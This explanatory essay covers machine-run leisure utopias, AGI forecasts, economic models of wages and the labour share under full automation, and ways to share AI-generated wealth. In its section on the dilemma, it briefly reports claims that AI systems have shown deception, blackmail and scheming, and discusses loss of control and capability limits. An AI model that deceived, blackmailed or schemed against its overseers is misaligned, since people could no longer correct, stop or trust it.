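# Superintelligent Machines, a Life of Leisure, and Limits on Machine Intelligence

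## What would a leisure utopia run by machines be?

A leisure utopia run by machines is an imagined society in which machines do all the necessary work and people live well without having to earn a living. The idea is older than the computer, but in the last few years the heads of some large technology companies have begun to describe something like it as a likely result of artificial intelligence (AI), and some have predicted when it will arrive. Others fear that machines able to run a whole economy could escape human control. One proposed safeguard is a capability limit, meaning any deliberate restriction on how intelligent, general or autonomous an AI system is. But a limit strict enough to make the machines safe might also leave people with most of their work.

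Several terms come up often in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, so that one system could both keep a firm's books and plan its research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its makers or users intend. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or FLOP per second. Compute matters because of the so-called scaling laws. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes these in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as the observation that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks.

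The more dramatic forecasts also depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. If the rounds come quickly enough, AI ability could rise rapidly from human level to far beyond it. Hendrik Luuk (2026) points out in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this hypothesis assumes returns do not diminish quickly. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, ability levels off.

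### Three different conditions

People often merge three conditions when they discuss a machine-run utopia. *Abundance* means that goods and services are cheap. In a *post-work society*, nobody needs a job to live well. *Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), describes a further step, the *post-instrumental condition*, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

Under abundance, a pharmacist still goes to work as she does today. Robots have made her groceries and her elderly mother's hip operation very cheap, so her salary buys more. But she still needs it for rent, because no machine can make more land in the middle of town. If the pharmacy lets her go, she will struggle to pay it.

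In a post-work society, machines run the pharmacy and a pharmacist receives an income whether or not she works. She may still spend a morning there advising customers because she enjoys it. On other days she gardens, helps her son with his algebra or takes her mother to the clinic. She is not idle, and her effort still makes a difference, since without it her tomatoes would die and her son would do badly at algebra.

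In the post-instrumental condition, that difference disappears too. A machine grows better tomatoes than she does and teaches algebra more patiently, and a drug gives her the fitness she used to get from digging. She can still dig, but her only reason is that she likes it. Bostrom supposes that human nature would by then be fully malleable, so she could change even her liking for it. His main question is what would give such a life its point.

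The step from abundance to a post-work society is largely political. Productive machines make goods cheap, but someone still has to provide an income for people without jobs, through taxes or a share of what the machines earn. A society could therefore reach abundance without becoming a post-work society. Even the fifteen-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 falls short, since people would still have jobs. The step beyond a post-work society is technical as well, because it requires machines that are better than people at teaching, care and everything else people do for one another.

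### An old hope with an old fear attached

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people had destroyed their advanced machines and banned new ones. A scholar had persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would end up as the masters. Readers still disagree about how seriously Butler meant this. In a later preface, he recalled that the first part of the book he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", an article on the same worry that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed under a pen name in June 1863.

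Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) comes closer to the modern worry, because its robots do what their inventor built them to do. These "humanoids" follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their services free of charge, replace police officers and bank tellers, and drive the main character, Underhill, out of his business selling simpler robots. They then forbid anything that might endanger a person, watch everything people do, and operate on the brains of those who resist so that they will be happy. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson wrote it just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb in mind, and was interested in technology that people had created with the best intentions.

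In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can use it to design a better one. This would lead to an "explosion" in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody has to work any more. Good left open whether the result would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Williamson's fictional humanoids have that aim. Their story proves nothing about real machines, but it shows a gap in Good's remedy, because much depends on how the designers define "serving".

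The better-known version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

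Gizmodo has noted that people who quote this passage almost always drop the proviso, which is a serious omission because the promise depends on it. It was also rather odd of Good to hope that the machine itself would explain how to control it, because people could safely rely on that explanation only if the machine were already on their side.

### What AI leaders promise now

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has at different times promised abundance and an end to compulsory work. In November 2025, he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, something like playing sports or a video game (Fortune, 2025). He compared it to growing vegetables, which some people do because they like it, even though buying them is much easier (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). He was vague about the date ("I don't know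 what long term is"), but he described a post-work society.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, reports that Musk, speaking at the White House on 29 September 2026, predicted "universal high income" rather than a basic income, and better medical care for everyone in the world than anyone in the room then had. He was much more cautious about work than he had been a year before, saying that jobs would change, as they always had, and that unemployment had not risen. He recalled that "computer" was once a job title and that whole buildings of people did calculations by hand.

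The two statements can be reconciled if jobs first evolve and later become optional. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reads the September remarks roughly this way, as a claim that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition. But the example of the human computers does not support the later stage. Those people found other work because the electronic computer was a narrow system that could calculate and do little else. Musk's reassurance about jobs depends on machines staying narrow, but he expects the high income to come from robots and superintelligence, and a superintelligence, being general, could do the replacement jobs as well.

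Hilotin also writes that Musk's vision would require far more capable AI, humanoid robots cheap and reliable enough for mass use, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and compute, all together. Nobody has yet demonstrated any of this at the scale Musk has in mind. Even if all of it arrived and goods became cheap, it would still be undecided who would pay for a universal income.

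Amodei expects machines at least as powerful as those Musk expects, but he promises less leisure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, the gains he expects are extremely rapid growth and faster progress in medicine. He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and wants governments to slow it, for instance with wage insurance or tax incentives for firms that keep their staff. He also thinks there is a decent possibility that large and lasting job loss happens anyway, because the technology broadly replicates human cognition. In that case he proposes long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He is optimistic that people could live with deep purpose beside machines that are better than everyone at everything, but he leaves society to work out how.

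Musk and Amodei differ less about the machines than about whether to welcome their effects. Musk treats optional work as the prize, while Amodei sees it as closer to a hazard that a rich society might learn to live with. Both run companies that stand to gain if customers and investors believe in the machines, which is a reason to read their forecasts with some care.

### How near are such machines?

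Amodei's timeline is among the shorter ones. In January 2026 he wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it might be considerably further out. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but it could control existing robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would exceed AGI as defined above and approach superintelligence in most fields.

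Amodei gives two reasons. The scaling trend has held for about a decade, and AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on its own successors. He thinks AI may also be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. The trend so far has been measured, but whether it will continue is uncertain, as Amodei himself says. The further claim that a clever system would transform the economy rests on argument, because nobody has yet seen this happen.

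The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. Kanchwala cites his estimate that AI will lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. The estimate is of output and gives no date for AGI, so it does not directly contradict Amodei's date, but the two are hard to reconcile. Amodei writes of a scenario in which the economy grows by 10 to 20 percent a year. One year at 10 percent would bring ten times the gain Acemoglu expects by 2035. If powerful AI arrives on Amodei's schedule, Acemoglu's estimate can be right only if businesses hardly use the technology.

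Luuk gives a reason to expect something in between, at least for physical goods. Any system, however intelligent, has to test its ideas, and a crop trial takes a season. Luuk simulated an artificial researcher that looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Greater intelligence helped it choose better hypotheses but did not make the tests faster. When it chose perfectly, it needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap exists because Luuk made each physical test a hundred times slower, so the simulation illustrates the argument more than it confirms it. Amodei, however, expects AI simulation to replace some of the slow experiments in drug development, which would shorten testing.

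If Luuk is even partly right, software could improve very fast while farms, hospitals and building sites change slowly. People might then have the machines they fear well before they have a life of leisure.

### The dilemma

For the pharmacist to stay at home, a machine has to do her whole job, including the cases that nobody wrote down in advance. It has to order stock, spend money and deal with customers and doctors for weeks without supervision, because if it needs her approval every ten minutes, she is still at work. For a leisure utopia, machines would have to do the same in nearly every other job.

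These abilities also make loss of control conceivable, meaning that people could no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking much faster than everyone else. He believes such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He rejects the view that training inevitably produces machines that seek power, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. But he reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, so he does not trust training alone to keep them obedient.

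A capability limit is meant to break the link between usefulness and danger, but it is not obvious that it can. Luuk would rather restrict what a system is allowed to do and know than how intelligent it is. That would also burden the pharmacist, who has to come in and order medicines if the machine may not order them by itself.

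## Would machines end the need to work?

The best-known forecast that machines would free people from most of their work is Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). It predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, provided that there were no important wars and no important increase in population. Keynes based this on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 percent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 percent a year. He expected some temporary "technological unemployment", because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it.

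Keynes suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the little work that would be left, partly because he thought the habit of working was so deeply ingrained that for a long time everyone would need to do some work to be content. He thought three hours a day would be enough.

### What happened to working hours

Keynes's forecast for income has held up, despite the wars and population growth that followed. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) found American output per head on track to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The forecast for working hours has held up less well. Full-time American workers worked about 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930, so Keynes was extending an existing trend. The week continued to shrink, to just under 39 hours in 1970, but then the decline stopped. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

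Working hours have fallen by 43 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Germany since 1870, according to an Our World in Data chart used in Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023). *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, worldwide, the average worker's year fell from about 3,200 hours in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025. Output per hour rose 24-fold over the same period, but output per head rose only 15-fold because people took part of the gain as free time.

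Andreescu and colleagues calculate that each 1 percent rise in productivity went with a fall in hours of about 0.15 percent. At that rate, an eightfold rise in productivity would shorten a 47-hour week to about 34 hours, and reaching 15 hours would take a rise of roughly two thousandfold. These projections are only a rough guide, because the ratio isn't fixed. Most of the shortening happened between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were pressing for it, so the researchers call the ratio "political". Their figures also leave out housework and care at home, which take roughly as many hours as the work that official statistics count.

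### Why people kept working

Keynes himself supplied part of the explanation. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as food, from needs that they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He thought people could satisfy the first kind fairly soon, but perhaps never the second. A family that wants the house beside the best school has to outbid other families, so it gets no closer if everyone's income doubles. People also find new things to spend money on. In *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point to ample evidence that people shift their spending toward things like healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer.

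Work has also become less unpleasant. In 1870, a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were hired farm labourers, doing hard and often dangerous work outdoors. Today the two groups make up about 1 percent. More than a third of workers are professionals or managers, and some of them would probably do their jobs for less money. Friedman takes this explanation seriously but doubts it accounts for the timing, since the move from farms and factories to offices was well under way long before the 1970s.

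His main explanation is that most Americans never received the income Keynes had predicted, so they had little extra to take as leisure. Average output kept growing, but a rising share of the gains went to people at the top. The median family's income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, more than fast enough to multiply it eightfold in a century. From 1973 to 2012 it grew by only 0.3 percent a year, which would add only about a third over a century. The workweek stopped shrinking at about the same time as income growth slowed.

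This fits the American record well, but it can't fully explain it. Income inequality widened in practically all rich countries, as Friedman himself says, yet working hours have fallen unusually little in the United States since the mid-twentieth century. Europeans now average about 1,600 hours a year, or roughly a 35-hour week with five weeks of holiday. Laws and union agreements seem to have mattered alongside pay. So even when machines made people more productive, shorter hours depended on workers receiving some of the gains and being able to insist on time off, which they could do because employers still needed them.

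### Why full automation would be different

People have predicted the end of work many times, and economists usually answer that such predictions commit the "lump-of-labour fallacy" of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to go round. When a machine takes over one job, the displaced workers look for others, which makes it cheaper to hire for new tasks, and the extra wealth creates new demand. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) accept this answer up to a point and cite an estimate that 63.5 percent of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940.

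But the answer holds only while machines stay narrow, as the electronic computers that replaced human ones did. Korinek and Juelfs recall the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers to farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. The horses had no new kind of work to move into.

Even then, people would not lose their jobs as soon as such a machine appeared, because it might be very expensive. But it would cap their pay. If a machine can do everything a pharmacist does for $30,000 a year, no employer has a commercial reason to pay her more than that, unless customers will pay extra for a human. As the machine gets cheaper, the cap falls. In the past she could retrain for work that was harder to automate, but with full automation, pay in every other job is capped too.

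### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out where wages would end up under these conditions. He defines AGI as existing once every kind of work could be done with some finite amount of compute. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control the necessary machinery, and he counts the energy along with the compute. He also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

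Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods or doing science. If it stayed fixed while everything else grew, its value would rise without limit. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing. His examples include hospitality, literature and perhaps the work of academic economists.

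In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people made all the deliveries, each extra delivery would become more valuable as machines produced more goods and the number of drivers stayed about the same. Eventually, it would be worth using compute for deliveries too. People might still drive alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify using compute for all of it, so people may keep some of it permanently.

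David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Economists may object that people and machines should be able to divide up work in the same way. Restrepo replies that the principle never required both sides to specialise completely. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices, and the machine economy would be the large country.

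Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, compute and labour combine in a new way. Before AGI they can multiply each other's value. Better software makes an accountant more productive, so her pay can rise with the technology. After AGI they simply add up, and a worker contributes the compute that she saves. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, total output is

Y = A × (Q + C × H)

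where Q is the supply of compute, H is the number of workers, C is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. In the full version, C differs from skill to skill and supplementary work has a term of its own.

The wage equals A × C, the amount one more worker adds to output. It does not depend on Q, so building more data centres raises output but not wages. People who do supplementary work earn somewhat less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If they earned more, firms would automate their jobs.

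A small example shows what this does to the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for working. Imagine a town with 100 workers, where one unit of compute could replace any worker and produces $50,000 of output a year. The town starts with 100 units of compute and later has 19,900.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Wage of each worker | $50,000 | $50,000 |
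| All wages together | $5 million | $5 million |
| Income from compute | $5 million | $995 million |
| Labour share | 50% | 0.5% |

Output has grown a hundredfold and nobody earns less than before, but the labour share has almost vanished, and it tends to zero if compute keeps growing. Workers who own none of the compute are no nearer to Keynes's fifteen-hour week, because they still have to work full time for the same $50,000. An equal share of the income from compute would bring each of them $9.95 million a year, so their income and leisure depend almost entirely on who owns it.

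The labour share has already been falling, and so far this has been compatible with higher pay. Autor and Kausik (2026) report in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent in the United States between 1987 and 2019. They estimate that the long decline accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019, because the automation behind it raised output more than enough to offset labour's smaller share. But their method assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because powerful firms kept more for themselves, wages would suffer. In their theory, further falls also reduce wages once the labour share drops below a certain level, so their results can't simply be extended to a share near zero.

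### How far off is the collapse?

Restrepo's own figures suggest that labour's share could stay high for some time after AGI arrived. He puts the peak capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21 FLOP per second and, when estimating the labour share, the work of one human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore amount to 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27. To match them, the world's computing capacity would have to grow about 8,000-fold on the lower estimate and 8 million-fold on the higher one. Even then, the labour share would be about half, as it is at the start of the example.

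Total computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 in the very long run, which would make the human contribution negligible. This reasoning uses the brain's computing power as a rough guess at the compute needed to replace a worker. Efficient software might do a job with far less compute than a brain uses, and the human share would then fall sooner.

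How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly, but if compute is plentiful and the know-how is missing, change comes in jumps. Consider a pharmacist who does three kinds of task, two of which machines can already do. She can spend all her time on the third, and she may earn a great deal while only people can do it. Once machines can do that one as well, she has no other task to move to, and her pay drops to the cost of the compute that could replace her.

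Restrepo considers what happens if AGI does scientific research. Each unit of compute then becomes more productive over time, so output grows faster than compute does. Growth doesn't explode without limit in his model, because ideas become harder to find and the supply of compute still determines how fast output grows. His equation implies that wages would rise too, though more slowly than output, because better technology multiplies the contribution of workers as well as machines. The labour share would still tend to zero. Wages stay level in the example because it leaves out scientific progress.

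### Objections to the model

In a formal reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian question whether compute can replace every kind of work. People watch athletes because they care about human struggle and achievement, which a faster robot would not give them. This objection barely weakens the result about growth, because Thompson and colleagues show that the economy could still grow without limit if machines automated only part of the work, as long as that part was large enough. The objection weakens the claim that compute can replace everyone more, since no amount of compute may be able to do an athlete's job.

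In the model, doubling compute and labour doubles output. But if production also needs rare earth minerals, energy or land, the economy may run short of those long before it runs short of thinking. People also wouldn't want ever more of the same goods, because some wants can be fully satisfied and others are for status, which nobody can mass-produce.

Scarcity also affects whether workers would be better off. Restrepo argues that as a group they could not lose, because they could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they had produced before. But he starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues reply that moving from today's partial automation to full automation is different, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Workers in that zone would also need land and materials, and would have to compete with the machine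 economy for them. Restrepo concedes this, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources. In the example town, the workers' $50,000 buys as much as before only if the owners of the compute don't drive up the rent.

Thompson and colleagues are least convinced by the assumption that computing power will keep growing on its own. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips and other parallel processors, which AI mostly uses, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Without further gains of either kind, more computing power would mean proportionally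 higher costs.

High automation costs can protect jobs for a long time. The commentators cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is useful evidence against sudden change, but the study concerns specialised vision systems and may not apply to a general system that a firm can put to many uses at once.

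### When a wage is too low to live on

Restrepo shows that wages would stay above zero, but a positive wage may still be too small to live on. Korinek and Juelfs account for this by calling labour economically redundant when the machines that could do a person's work cost less than that person's subsistence. This could happen fairly quickly even if the machines are very expensive at first. If replacing a worker initially costs $1 billion and the cost halves every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years.

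The two analyses differ on how far wages could fall. In Restrepo's basic model, the pay of someone whom compute can replace settles at a fixed level, because the output from each unit of compute does too. Korinek and Juelfs allow for machines that keep getting cheaper relative to the food and shelter a person needs, which they think is likely if machines become increasingly better than people at turning energy and raw materials into useful things. Whether full automation would leave wages low or make them unlivable depends largely on which assumption is right, and nobody has data that could settle it.

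Korinek and Juelfs describe three situations a person might face. Suppose staying alive costs $20,000 a year. In the first and worst situation, she dies because the most she could earn, plus any other income, is less than $20,000. In the second, she works, either because her other income is below $20,000 and she needs the money, or because it is above $20,000 but she values the extra money more than the free time. In the third, she stops working because her other income is high enough, or the wage she could earn low enough, that work is no longer worth her while.

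The pharmacist could go through all of these situations with no change in her abilities. If she earns $60,000 and has no other income, she works because she needs the money. If a cheap machine cuts what she can earn to $12,000, she can't live on her wages. If she also receives $25,000 from elsewhere, she can get by, and she may well decide that another $12,000 isn't worth a year of full-time work. Automation lowers her wage in the last two cases, but she can afford to stop working only when she has the other income.

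Korinek and Juelfs take the view of a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally. They conclude that a society growing rich from machines should phase out work gradually, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least. Many present welfare systems do the opposite and press low-paid people to take jobs. In their view, people who enjoy their work enough should keep doing it, regardless of how much they produce.

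### What work would be left for people?

People could still have work to do under full automation because of comparative advantage. As long as compute is scarce, using it for one task means giving up another, so it can make sense to leave some work to people even if machines would do it better. This implies that some tasks would remain for people, but not that there would be many or that they would pay a living wage. Korinek and Juelfs add that trade theory takes a country's population as given, whereas a firm choosing between a worker and a machine has to cover what each costs to keep.

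People's tastes are another reason some work might remain. Chess computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. They may also want a priest or a live musician to be human. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs". For these jobs to support many people, they say, customers would have to be able to tell a person from a machine, keep preferring the person even when the machine was clearly better, and have enough money to pay for that preference. The second condition seems secure for sport, where people pay to see human effort, but much less so for medicine. A parent with a very sick child would probably choose the better diagnosis, which is roughly Restrepo's reply to those who stress the human touch.

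Some people would object to a machine judge on moral grounds. They think a person who can be held responsible should decide whether someone goes to prison, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This objection could protect some jobs more firmly than taste does, because it doesn't depend on people being better at the work. But if the objection is a worry about bad verdicts, it will weaken as the machines improve. There are also few judges, so even a firm moral rule would not protect most workers' jobs.

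### What employment data show so far

The overall figures show no sign that work is ending. Andreescu and colleagues find that the share of working-age people worldwide who have work has stayed at about 60 to 65 percent since 1800, and that in most regions it has risen in recent decades as more women took jobs. Musk also remarked in September 2026 that unemployment had not gone up.

The most worrying figures concern young people. On the concern that AI is displacing workers, Autor and Kausik cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

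People disagree about what the gap means. Perhaps AI now does the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners, in which case older workers may be next. Or perhaps firms in fields such as software cut back on hiring for other reasons, and beginners suffered most because they were looking for a first job. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI doesn't separate these explanations, because the jobs also differ in other ways. Falling youth employment by itself is also a poor guide to AI's effect. In most parts of the world, fewer than half of men aged 15 to 24 now work, mainly because they stay in education longer.

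Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would fit ordinary mechanisation, in which a machine takes over some tasks and people move to others. There would be evidence for something like Restrepo's world if displaced workers found that machines already did the jobs they turned to next, and if pay followed the price of compute across many occupations. The 2026 figures are too early and too narrow to test for that.

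### No work needed, or no work that pays?

"The end of work" can mean that nobody's work is needed or that work doesn't pay enough to live on. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his AGI economy nobody would notice much difference. People in that economy could still have paying jobs. Wages can also fall too low to live on while the economy still needs workers. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to switch on the machines every morning. The job is essential, but it takes only one person, and if millions compete for it the wage can fall below the cost of living.

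A leisure society requires the first condition and an income that doesn't come from work. Cheap machines could create the second condition without providing that income. The pharmacist would have plenty of free time under either condition, but under the second she would spend it looking for a job that covers the rent.

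## Who would own the wealth and hold power?

In a fully automated economy like Restrepo's, the pharmacist could live without her job only if she owned some of the machines or received part of the income they produced.

Wages spread income widely without anyone planning it, because each person has one brain and can't inherit another. Capital is less evenly spread because people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the distribution of income and wealth using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated, because only a handful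 of firms can afford to train a leading system, and the owner of a finished one can copy it almost instantly onto all the hardware available.

As labour's share of income falls, inequality rises even if the ownership of capital doesn't change. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued that inequality could rise without bound, because the most patient investors will own an ever larger part of the world if machines can replace all labour, returns on capital are high, and families pass on their fortunes. *Dos Capital*, thezvi's blog post on their essay, accepts the arithmetic but doubts that people would remain the owners, since the best investors will be AI systems if such systems are allowed to hold property.

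### Which machines would earn the income?

Growiec and colleagues describe production with the equation

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where Y is output, K is physical capital, H is human mental work and AI is AI software. Physical capital includes chips and robots as well as ordinary buildings and equipment. G combines human and AI thinking into instructions, and F combines the instructions with the equipment that carries them out. Extra equipment is of little use without extra instructions, and the other way round.

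If AI remains a tool that people have to direct, human labor stays scarce and wages keep a stable share of income. The long-run result is much the same if AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, because workers move to the remaining tasks and earn more there. The owners of AI may take a large share of income for a while, but inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level.

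The result changes with "transformative AI", which Growiec and colleagues define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, but so does the share earned by AI software, while the share earned by physical capital rises towards 100 percent. Anyone who has the software can copy it, but somebody has to build each chip and robot, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. AI companies might make enormous profits in the meantime, but eventually the income goes to the owners of the data centres and robots.

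The framework is theoretical and produces no quantitative forecasts. It leaves market structure open and assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best software could probably charge much more than its software contributes, and income from software would then shrink more slowly or not at all.

### Cash, shares, taxes and compute

Most proposals for sharing the income are versions of a few basic ones. A *universal basic income* is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. With a *public fund*, the state owns shares and pays out the returns or spends them on services. *Universal basic capital* gives people shares of their own. The state can also tax the machines or own the compute.

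| Remedy | Who pays | Effect on investment | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Whoever pays the tax behind it | Depends on that tax | Lasts if it rises with capital income |
| Public fund | Taxpayers, or firms that hand over shares | Small if the fund buys shares at market prices | Lasts if governments don't raid it |
| Universal basic capital | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink | Small if investors expect it to happen only once | Lasts if people can't sell their shares |
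| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Owners of the machines | Discourages building and may drive it abroad | Lasts, because machines earn nearly everything |
| Tax on the use of AI | AI firms and their customers | Makes it less profitable to develop and use AI | Fades as software's share of income shrinks |
| Publicly owned compute | Taxpayers, who buy the chips | The state has to keep investing | Lasts while the state keeps replacing old chips |

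A basic income reduces inequality less than people might expect. Suppose one person has $20,000 a year and another has $200,000, and the state gives each $10,000. The poorer person is much better off, but the gap is still $180,000. Growiec and colleagues therefore treat the payment as neutral and say that its effect on inequality depends on the tax that funds it. A fixed payment would also become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so it has to rise with output or capital income. The owners of capital would have reason to lobby against that.

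Trials of basic income generally find that recipients work only slightly less and feel more secure, although no country has adopted it permanently. These results ease the worry that people would stop working, but they don't settle the harder question of whether a state could fund the payments after most wages had disappeared.

Among the remedies that Growiec and colleagues compare, only universal basic capital changes who owns the machines. One version would make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Sales of these shares would have to be restricted, because people who needed money would otherwise sell to people who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood add that handing out shares in AI companies early would insure people against losing their wages,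 since the shares would be worth a great deal in the futures where that happened.

A capital tax can produce the same distribution of income without changing who owns the capital. But owners would still have a strong incentive to hide it or move it abroad, so most such plans depend on agreements between countries. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objects to such a tax, citing research by the libertarian Cato Institute that links higher corporate taxes with less research spending and fewer patents. This link doesn't show how many data centres a tax would prevent when the returns on them are very high, but the warning is fair because fewer machines would mean less income to share.

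Governments could instead tax AI by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents Korinek and Lockwood's view that such a tax might work while people are still the main consumers, but that a tax on hardware might work better once AI systems use much of what the economy produces. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because a token tax falls on software, whose share of income is shrinking.

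Taxes on consumption discourage investment less than capital taxes do, but they collect little if most output goes into building more machines. Land is attractive to tax because it can't move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today.

Growiec and colleagues examine *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues in which governments cap the total number of robots and chips and auction permits to build them. The revenue goes to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Evasion is harder than with an ordinary capital tax because the state collects the money before anyone builds the machines.

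Under public ownership of compute, the state could rent out its data centres and distribute the income, or it could hand out the compute itself. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of a powerful AI system's capacity to use, sell or donate. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, this would give people a claim on hardware, the resource that stays scarce. Public ownership would also put the government in charge of the machines everyone depended on.

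Sharing the wealth is harder for countries that own few of the machines. If foreigners own the data centres, a government has little to distribute, and it can't tax profits made elsewhere. One proposal tries to address this by basing each firm's contribution on its sales in the country.

### What would a capital tax pay each person?

The payment is easy to calculate. If a state taxes capital income at rate t and divides the revenue equally, each person gets

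payment = t × s × Y / N

where s is capital's share of national income, Y is national income and N is the number of people.

A country of 100 million people might have a national income of $8 trillion, with 40 percent going to capital, roughly as in the United States. A 25 percent tax on that capital income would raise $800 billion, or $8,000 per person.

The example takes its modest rise in output from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). In the paper's scenario where the gains are shared most evenly, AI makes the American economy 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. The last column assumes something closer to full automation, with ten times the output and a capital share of 90 percent.

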